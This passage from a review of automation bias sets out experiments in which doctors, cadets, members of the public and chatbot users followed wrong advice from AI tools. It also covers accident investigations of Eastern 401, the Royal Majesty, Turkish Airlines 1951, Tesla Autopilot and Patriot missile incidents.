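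Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this difference could be partly chance.

### Advice from language models

A chatbot can give reasons for its diagnosis, which makes its mistakes more persuasive but also gives the doctor more to check. Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong reasons in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half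 of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

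These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The effect on physicians who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably larger still.

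Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to flawed recommendations. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice, and the flawed recommendations may not have left physicians worse off than they would have been alone.

Doctors and nurses sometimes follow advice that they do not fully trust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small 2026 study, mostly of nurses, in which participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. It suggests that people may accept a doubtful recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify.

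*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* refers to experiments in which people had opened enough information to see that the prescribing software was wrong but made the error anyway. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing", and it resembles the airline pilots' phantom memories of fire indicators. A record of which pages a doctor opened is therefore poor evidence that the doctor checked the advice.

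### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, participants never find out whether they were right. Working doctors sometimes do, and they might stop trusting an aid that keeps failing. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) with practising physicians and a fictitious treatment. An AI system classified each fictitious patient as highly or only slightly sensitive to the treatment. The physicians decided whether to give the treatment and then saw whether the patient recovered.

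The AI's classification of patients did not predict how well the treatment worked. In the first experiment the treatment was moderately effective, equally so for both types of patient, and in the second it did not work at all. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that in both experiments the physicians gave the treatment more often to patients whom the AI had labelled as highly sensitive, and judged it more effective for them. Most did not use the recoveries they saw to correct the label. The same researchers had found this pattern in the general population a year earlier.

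The physicians had good reason to believe the label at first, since they knew nothing else about the invented treatment, but their failure to revise that belief later is harder to defend. One likely reason for it is that acting on a label changes the evidence a doctor sees. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. A doctor who gives a useless drug to 18 of 20 "sensitive" patients will see about nine of them get better, and will have only two untreated patients to compare them with. The doctor treats "insensitive" patients less often, and so sees fewer apparent successes among them. Counting successes will therefore seem to confirm the label, and the doctor has to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients to notice that the drug does nothing.

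The result is some evidence against the idea that doctors will learn from experience not to over-rely on a faulty aid. Learning could be easier or harder in a real hospital, where doctors can consult colleagues and published research but often wait months to hear a patient's outcome or never hear it.

### The role of medical experience

More experienced doctors are usually harder to mislead. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI. The study expressed automation bias as a ratio, where a value above 1 means the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. The ratio was 1.4 for students, 1.2 for physicians with up to five years of experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten years, and 0.9 for those with eleven or more.

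The senior doctors resisted bad advice more and accepted good advice more, which is close to appropriate reliance. The study's second ratio, for people who kept a wrong answer although the AI had offered the right one, also fell with experience, from 1.1 among students to 0.68 in the most senior group. This means the senior doctors were not resisting bad advice by ignoring the AI altogether.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a sharper divide among 20 radiologists in training. The trainees read written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. They then graded the findings and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that agreed with expert opinion and one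 with an estimate that contradicted it.

Among trainees in their first three years, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% with accurate estimates to 45.3% with wrong ones. For cancers, it fell from 92% to 48%, which in a clinic could mean cancers left untreated. Among trainees in their fourth and fifth years, the share hardly changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. These senior trainees also distrusted the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5. The junior trainees gave the wrong estimates a 3 and the accurate ones a 4, but often followed the wrong ones anyway.

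Part of the difference is due to skill. Even with accurate estimates, the junior trainees graded only 44% of the cancers correctly. People who cannot read the evidence well have less reason to overrule an aid. In the older research that Goddard reviewed, inexperienced users made more errors with faulty aids, but in one study they also gained the most from using an aid.

How much experience protects doctors is less clear. Wrong advice barely affected the performance of the senior trainees in the breast study, while the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were wrong on more than half of the mislabelled images. A difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. The trainees read a report that already described the findings, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the accurate ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a low score beside a description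 of a typical cancer was an obvious contradiction. The radiologists had to find and interpret the features themselves.

Among the pathology experts, reliance also fell slightly with experience. Their score on Lee's variant of the weight of advice fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. The more experienced experts may have been more discerning or just more stubborn.

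### Why the rates range from 7% to most cases

Set side by side, the results look almost impossible to reconcile:

| Experiment | How often the aid was wrong | Own answer first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Yes, two weeks earlier | 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Not required | Scores 11.6 points lower across all cases |
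| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half of the cases | No | 55% of junior and 11% of senior trainees' decisions wrong after wrong advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 images, after 10 correct | No | 80% of inexperienced and 55% of very experienced radiologists' readings wrong after wrong advice |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the denominators. The 80% in the mammography experiment is a share of the 12 images with wrong suggestions. As a share of all 40 images, errors on those 12 come to 24% for the inexperienced radiologists and 16% for the very experienced. The 7% for the pathologists is already a share of all assessments, so the gap shrinks from more than tenfold to between twofold and fourfold. It would shrink further if one could exclude the errors the radiologists would have made without any suggestion.

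The scoring also differed. The radiologists had to choose the right category on a scale, while the pathologists' estimates only had to fall on the correct side of 25%. If a sample contained 60% tumour cells and a bad prediction lowered an expert's estimate to 35%, the estimate would still count as correct.

Some of the remaining difference may depend on whether people form a view before they see the advice. The four studies of negative consultations in Goddard's review recorded an answer first and found low rates, as did the pathology study. People who have already answered can compare the advice with their own answer, and perhaps take some pride in defending it. But the pathologists had two weeks to forget their first estimates, so commitment probably explains little of their result. The method itself would also be expected to produce low rates, because it leaves out everyone who was wrong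 from the start. A proper test would randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the same advice.

The radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had good reason to trust the suggestions, because the first ten were correct and so were most of the rest. The trainees in the breast study saw wrong estimates in about half of their cases. The simulator experiments suggest that people watch an aid more closely when it fails often. The contrast between these two studies fits that idea, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

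A dependable aid can do much less harm than an unreliable one, even if it misleads its users more often when it is wrong. An aid that is wrong in 30% of cases and misleads its users in half of those causes 15 errors per 100 cases, while one that is wrong in 2% of cases and misleads them in four out of five of those causes fewer than 2. Real products can clearly be useful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to standard mammogram reading or reading with AI support, which raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. According to this review, the evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors' performance is much weaker, because it comes from single studies or from designs with clear limits, and the size and duration of the harm remain unknown.

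### When doctors discount good advice

Doctors can also rely too little on AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists often discount good AI advice and give too much weight to their own reading. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues found that they relied little on AI advice, though more when it was correct. The pathologists in Rosbach's study were also reluctant to accept AI predictions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the predictions were right.

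Ignoring good advice can make doctors much less accurate than they could be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have discounted its answers, but they may also have asked it poor questions or not used it much, and the scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

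According to Medical Economics, the JAMA essay's case against pairing people with a consistently better AI draws on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The meta-analysis found that such pairings led to losses, but that working together improved the results where people were better than the AI on their own. Doctors who overrule a better AI too often would produce such losses.

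The same doctor can rely on advice too much, by accepting it when it is wrong, and too little, by rejecting it when it is right. Goddard cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which physicians were more likely to take a system's advice when they were less confident in their own diagnosis. This helps if doctors are least confident when they are wrong, but advice can change how confident they feel. The pathology experts were more confident on average with the AI's help, and they relied on it more in the assessments they felt most confident about. Agreement with the AI may have reassured them, even when it was wrong.

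## Experiments with soldiers, the public and chatbot users

Doctors can check an aid's advice against years of training. Researchers have also tested people without such expertise, using tasks that anyone can learn in a few minutes or attempt with general knowledge.

### Identifying aircraft as friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. Participants learned a few distinguishing features and practised on five aircraft with feedback. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. After each answer they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described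 this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. There were two possible answers and the advice was right in a random half of the rounds, so it would contradict the first answer about half the time. If participants hardly ever changed an answer that the adviser supported, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

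People were not generally averse to algorithms. When the adviser was extensively tested, they changed their answers most often for a human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they changed them more often for an AI. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored people on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. The switching rate alone cannot establish that, because it counts corrected mistakes and new mistakes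 alike. Their accuracy data offer better support, since among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the advice against what they saw. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to count rounds with correct advice in the total, although nobody could make this error in them. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3%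 for the cadets, after adjustment for several differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%. These figures probably exaggerate people's reluctance. They are shares of 1,592 and 516 rounds, and those totals are about what one would expect if they included every easy round with AI advice. Only about half of those rounds had correct advice, so a rate of 45% would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. In many of the rounds counted as rejections, the person's first answer was probably already right, so there was nothing to change. It is therefore unclear how often people turned down a correction they needed, or whether cadets did so less than the public.

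The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better established, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public. They knew more about AI, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public group. They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when chatbots were far more familiar. The adjusted rates account for practice scores, sex, age and AI background, but not for the survey year or the factors that lead people to apply to West Point and get in.

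The task can produce only commission errors. Participants could change their answer only when they received a recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether cadets would miss a threat that an aid failed to flag. The participants also did not face the danger and confusion that surround real air-defence errors.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Chatbot users usually choose whether to ask for advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, preserved that choice in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a GPT-4o assistant could consult it on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made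 it give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did so and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The rate across all three experiments was 73.2%. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, including those on which they did not consult the assistant:

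| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 points when it was wrong. The loss is much smaller than the 79.8% because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the assistant. If the assistant had no effect on puzzles where people didn't consult it, the loss is about 27 correct answers per 100 consultations.

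People with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. They had some reason to expect more accurate answers, since ChatGPT is normally good at short sums. But they could have checked its answers with a little arithmetic, so many of their errors meet the test for automation bias.

Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. People whose assistant was wrong more often were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence in each answer, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

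The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the assistant, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often under time pressure (72.3% of consultations) as without it (74.6%). But in Shaw and Nave's pooled data from the three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 points less often than usual. Some of them evidently doubted the assistant but had no time to solve the puzzle.

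In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice in 42.3% of consultations, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

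The incentives and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Compared with working alone, having a wrong assistant lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and feedback and 19 points with them. Motivated people solved more puzzles on their own, so they had more correct answers to lose. The comparison is rough because the unaided figures come from only one puzzle per person.

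People resisted wrong advice better if they trusted AI less, enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test. Trust in AI was the most consistent of these predictors. In the second experiment, neither reasoning scores nor enjoyment of effortful thinking predicted whether people followed the assistant once they had consulted it.

### Whether "cognitive surrender" is more than automation bias

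Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as their own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. They also argue that automation bias refers to specific errors with automated tools, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating.

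The experiments do not establish that difference. When the assistant was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted participants who followed it as surrendering and those who overrode it and answered correctly as offloading. But the final answer does not show whether a participant was thinking. Someone who independently but wrongly concluded that the ball costs 10 cents, and then found that the assistant agreed, would count as having surrendered.

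The idea of uncritical acceptance is also much older than chatbots. It was part of Mosier and Skitka's original account of automation bias and matches what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form.

Shaw and Nave's best argument comes from the feedback experiment. They reason that if people followed the assistant only because they thought it accurate, learning of their errors should have made them defer to it less. People did defer less, but they still followed wrong advice in more than half of consultations. However, seven puzzles gave them little chance to learn, and a person who learned that an answer was wrong might have blamed bad luck.

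Unlike automation bias, cognitive surrender also covers the unthinking acceptance of answers that happen to be correct. That could matter if people gradually lose the ability to do without the assistant, but these short experiments did not test this. When the advice is wrong, cognitive surrender is for now best treated as automation bias in a new setting, together with an unproven theory of what happens in the person's mind.

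### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether people answer questions when they don't know the answer, whereas the puzzle experiments measured whether people answered correctly. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

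In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it only 9.2%. The AI's answers must therefore have replaced some correct answers that people knew or would have guessed, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

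Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one experiment. When no money was at stake, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. They note that one would normally expect a suggestion that conflicts with a person's tentative answer to lower confidence.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. They consulted the AI less often than the other participants and, when it was available, answered more questions correctly. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the payments on declining, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three.

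Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A person who believed the AI was usually right would have been sensible to use its answer. Their mistake would be that belief, which nothing in the experiment corrected. Without stakes, there was no penalty for a wrong guess, so the fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to call an error.

The choice of questions also limits how far the results apply. Marcoccia and colleagues tried several stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, the effect would often help, because many of the extra answers would be correct.

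### Reliance after people see an error

Dietvorst and colleagues observed algorithm aversion after people saw an algorithm make an error, but Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people's reliance on AI depends partly on whether a task seems objective, whether they can override the algorithm and whether someone describes it as an expert.

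Anthis and colleagues tested how people respond to errors by a modern AI tool, which may fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

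Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, because failing at an easy task makes a tool seem unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

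If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had observed, a chance to win 50 cents would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. People bid well below this benchmark for the most reliable tool, as algorithm aversion would predict. But between one failure and five, their bids fell by only 6 cents while the benchmark fell by 20, so they also reacted too little to the additional errors. The benchmark is generous, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so. Some may also have bid low to avoid the risk of losing money.

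A well-known robot experiment produced a much more extreme result. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For half of the 26 volunteers in the main experiment, it did this badly. It went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

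While the volunteers were in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost.

The researchers then tried more blatant failures with a few more people. In one variation the robot appeared to have broken down, and in another it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and only three left through the marked exit.

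The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. The volunteers may also have kept following it because they had been instructed to do so at the start of the session. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few participants noticed the exit sign and that they rated the emergency low for realism. People who suspected the emergency was staged had little reason to fear a wrong turn. The back exit in the main experiment was also a plausible way out, so following the robot there was not clearly a mistake. The dark room provides better evidence of over-reliance, but only six people faced that choice.

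The same team had found nearly the opposite in simulated evacuations, where one mistake by a robot could cause a large loss of trust (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016). In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, they found that an apology or a promise to do better could restore trust if the robot gave it when asking people to follow it again. Participants in the simulations chose between exits on a screen, while the volunteers in the real building had to find their own alternatives through smoke, with a brightly lit robot in front of them.

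### Why some designs find under-reliance and others over-reliance

Whether a study finds over-reliance or under-reliance depends partly on how often the researchers make the aid wrong. Suppose people defer to an aid in half of their disagreements with it, whether or not it is right. If the aid is right in 90 out of 100 disagreements, they will reject correct advice 45 times and follow wrong advice 5 times, which looks like under-reliance. If it is right in only 10, they will reject correct advice 5 times and follow wrong advice 45 times, which looks like over-reliance. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was almost always wrong, so they could observe over-reliance but had little chance of finding under-reliance.

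The aircraft and puzzle experiments both used advice that was right about half the time, so the accuracy of the advice doesn't explain why their results differ. One explanation is how researchers counted. The aircraft figures appear to count people who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice, which inflates under-reliance. The puzzle figures leave some of it out, because the rate at which people followed the assistant covers only those who chose to ask. In the first puzzle experiment, participants didn't consult the assistant on nearly half of the puzzles. When they did consult it and it was right, they rejected its answer only 7.3% of the time, so that rate alone suggests almost no under-reliance. They could have solved every puzzle on which the assistant was right by always asking it and following its answer, but they solved 71.0% of those puzzles.

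Participants in the aircraft task had also already committed to an answer and had to change it to follow the advice, while chatbot users could ask before forming a view. Those who asked were probably more willing to accept help. The choice to ask cannot explain the whole difference, because Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically in their last experiment and people still declined only 1% of questions when no money was at stake.

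Whether people follow advice probably also depends on what they can compare it with. In the aircraft task, they could compare visible features, and their practice results showed them how good they were. On the film questions, they had at best a vague memory to weigh against a definite answer from the AI. The puzzles contained everything needed to check the assistant, but checking required arithmetic, and people had little reason to start because a wrong answer seemed obviously right.

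## Accident investigations in aviation, shipping, driving and air defence

Participants in the experiments knew that nobody would be hurt, whereas accident investigators study people whose mistakes had real consequences. Investigators often have recordings of what the instruments showed and what the crew said. However, they can rarely establish how the same people would have performed without the automation, and they usually find several causes.

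### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 with 176 people on board was approaching Miami when the light that should have shown the nose wheel was locked down did not come on. The pilots broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and engaged the autopilot while they investigated. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the flight and voice recorders to reconstruct what happened next in its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

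Nearly five minutes before the crash, the autopilot stopped holding the altitude. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the control wheel by accident as he turned to speak to the second officer. The autopilot stayed on, but in a mode that only held the aircraft's angle and responded to light pressure on the wheel. One or both pilots later reduced engine power, probably to control the speed, and the aircraft began to sink.

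The altimeters and other flight instruments showed the descent. A chime also sounded for half a second when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, 94 seconds before impact, but nobody mentioned it. The captain and first officer were busy with the jammed light fitting, while the second officer was below the cockpit trying to see the wheel. The first officer remarked on the altitude only seven seconds before the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed 101 people, including two who died later of their injuries.

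About half a minute before the crash, an air traffic controller noticed an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display. He knew the display could briefly show wrong altitudes, so he asked the crew how things were going, and their reply reassured him. He discounted a correct reading partly because the equipment sometimes gave false ones, much as people in the simulator experiments came to distrust an alarm that sounded too often.

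The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of the flight, because the light had distracted them. It discussed "overreliance" on automatic equipment as a growing problem but did not include it in the probable cause. It also found that the pilots did not know how little force would change the flight path in the mode the autopilot had entered, which Eastern's rules had kept them from using in service. The crew did rely on the autopilot to hold their altitude, but distraction and unfamiliarity with that mode explain much of why nobody noticed when it stopped doing so.

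### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates in the same way as by satellite positions, and the ship drifted west of its route. After about 33 hours it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

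The GPS receiver gave only a feeble warning, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen away from the main console. The autopilot had its own alarm for bad positions, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same speed and compass data, the two positions always agreed, so the alarm did not sound.

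The officers had better evidence from other sources. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. A depth alarm might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it on its in-port setting. Lookouts reported red lights that ships on the planned route do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead.

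The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot repeated its error. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar where he expected the one that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes, and did not confirm it by sight. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer then took over and never saw the next buoy, but because the GPS showed the ship on track, he told the captain that he had. He did not act on the lookouts' reports.

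The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system first in its statement of probable cause, and concluded that they were in effect "sailing the map display". The statement also names poor training by the cruise line, bad equipment design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. His conduct is a clear case of the strong form of automation bias, because he deferred to the screen despite contrary evidence. Widening the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles would have taken little effort and shown him Nantucket.

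### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one read −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used that reading, entered a landing mode that normally starts below 27 feet, and cut the engines to idle. The autopilot, which used the correct altimeter on the right, kept raising the nose to stay on the path to the runway, and the aircraft lost speed.

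At first, this looked normal. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual approach path, so the pilots wanted it to descend and slow down. But the speed indicator showed when the speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected, and at 126 knots its frame changed colour and began to flash. The nose was also far too high. The pilots were still working through their landing checklist and reacted only when a stall warning shook the control column at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled them back. The throttles reached full power nine seconds after the warning began, by which time the aircraft was too low to recover.

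The Dutch Safety Board blamed the altimeter fault, the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch, and their mishandling of the stall warning. It noted that the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing if they had not finished preparing for it by 1,000 feet. It also criticised Boeing, which in 2004 had reviewed two incidents where false altimeter readings set off the same landing mode in the air, and had concluded that pilots had enough warning to intervene. Boeing's in-flight manuals did not explain how a faulty left altimeter would affect the autothrottle.

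The Board had also commissioned a study from Sidney Dekker, a specialist in human factors, or how people work with technology. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) put much more weight on what the crew could have known. They had noticed the altimeter fault, and Boeing's documents gave them reason to believe that using the right-hand autopilot would protect them from it. Their training had not covered the fact that the autothrottle always used the left altimeter. The display also showed the word RETARD for both the landing mode and an ordinary descent mode.

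Dekker calls the accident an "automation surprise". For 70 seconds the aircraft did what the pilots wanted, and then they had to notice that the engines had not powered up again to hold the selected speed. People are poor at noticing when something fails to happen, especially when they have no reason to expect the failure.

This account explains well why the crew did not suspect the autothrottle. It is less convincing as a full explanation of why none of the three pilots in the cockpit acted on the falling speed for about half a minute, since pilots are supposed to monitor speed on every approach, even when they suspect no fault. Automation bias probably contributed, but the crew had a much better excuse than the second officer of the Royal Majesty, who ignored repeated signs over nearly two hours.

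### Tesla's Autopilot

Drivers get far less training in automation than pilots or ships' officers. Tesla's Autopilot helps to steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. The driver, who had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, died in the collision. The trailer itself was the evidence that the system was wrong, and a driver could see it only by looking at the road.

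The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, later examined nearly 1,000 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal ones in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role". It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. If the misuse was foreseeable, the drivers' inattention was partly a design problem. Shortly before the 2016 crash, Tesla's then president, who was presumably well informed about the system, tested it and admitted in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls.

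In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, the regulator opened a new investigation into both the steering feature and the update. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that the update came without training and that drivers could easily skip the written summary of the changes.

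### Patriot and the USS Vincennes

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice misclassified allied aircraft as threats, and its missiles killed three people. Patriot can detect and identify targets, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the Patriot incidents that year, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target.

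In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a chain of human and machine failures. It found fault with Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training favoured rote drills over judgement. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the result as automation bias that the organisation had built in.

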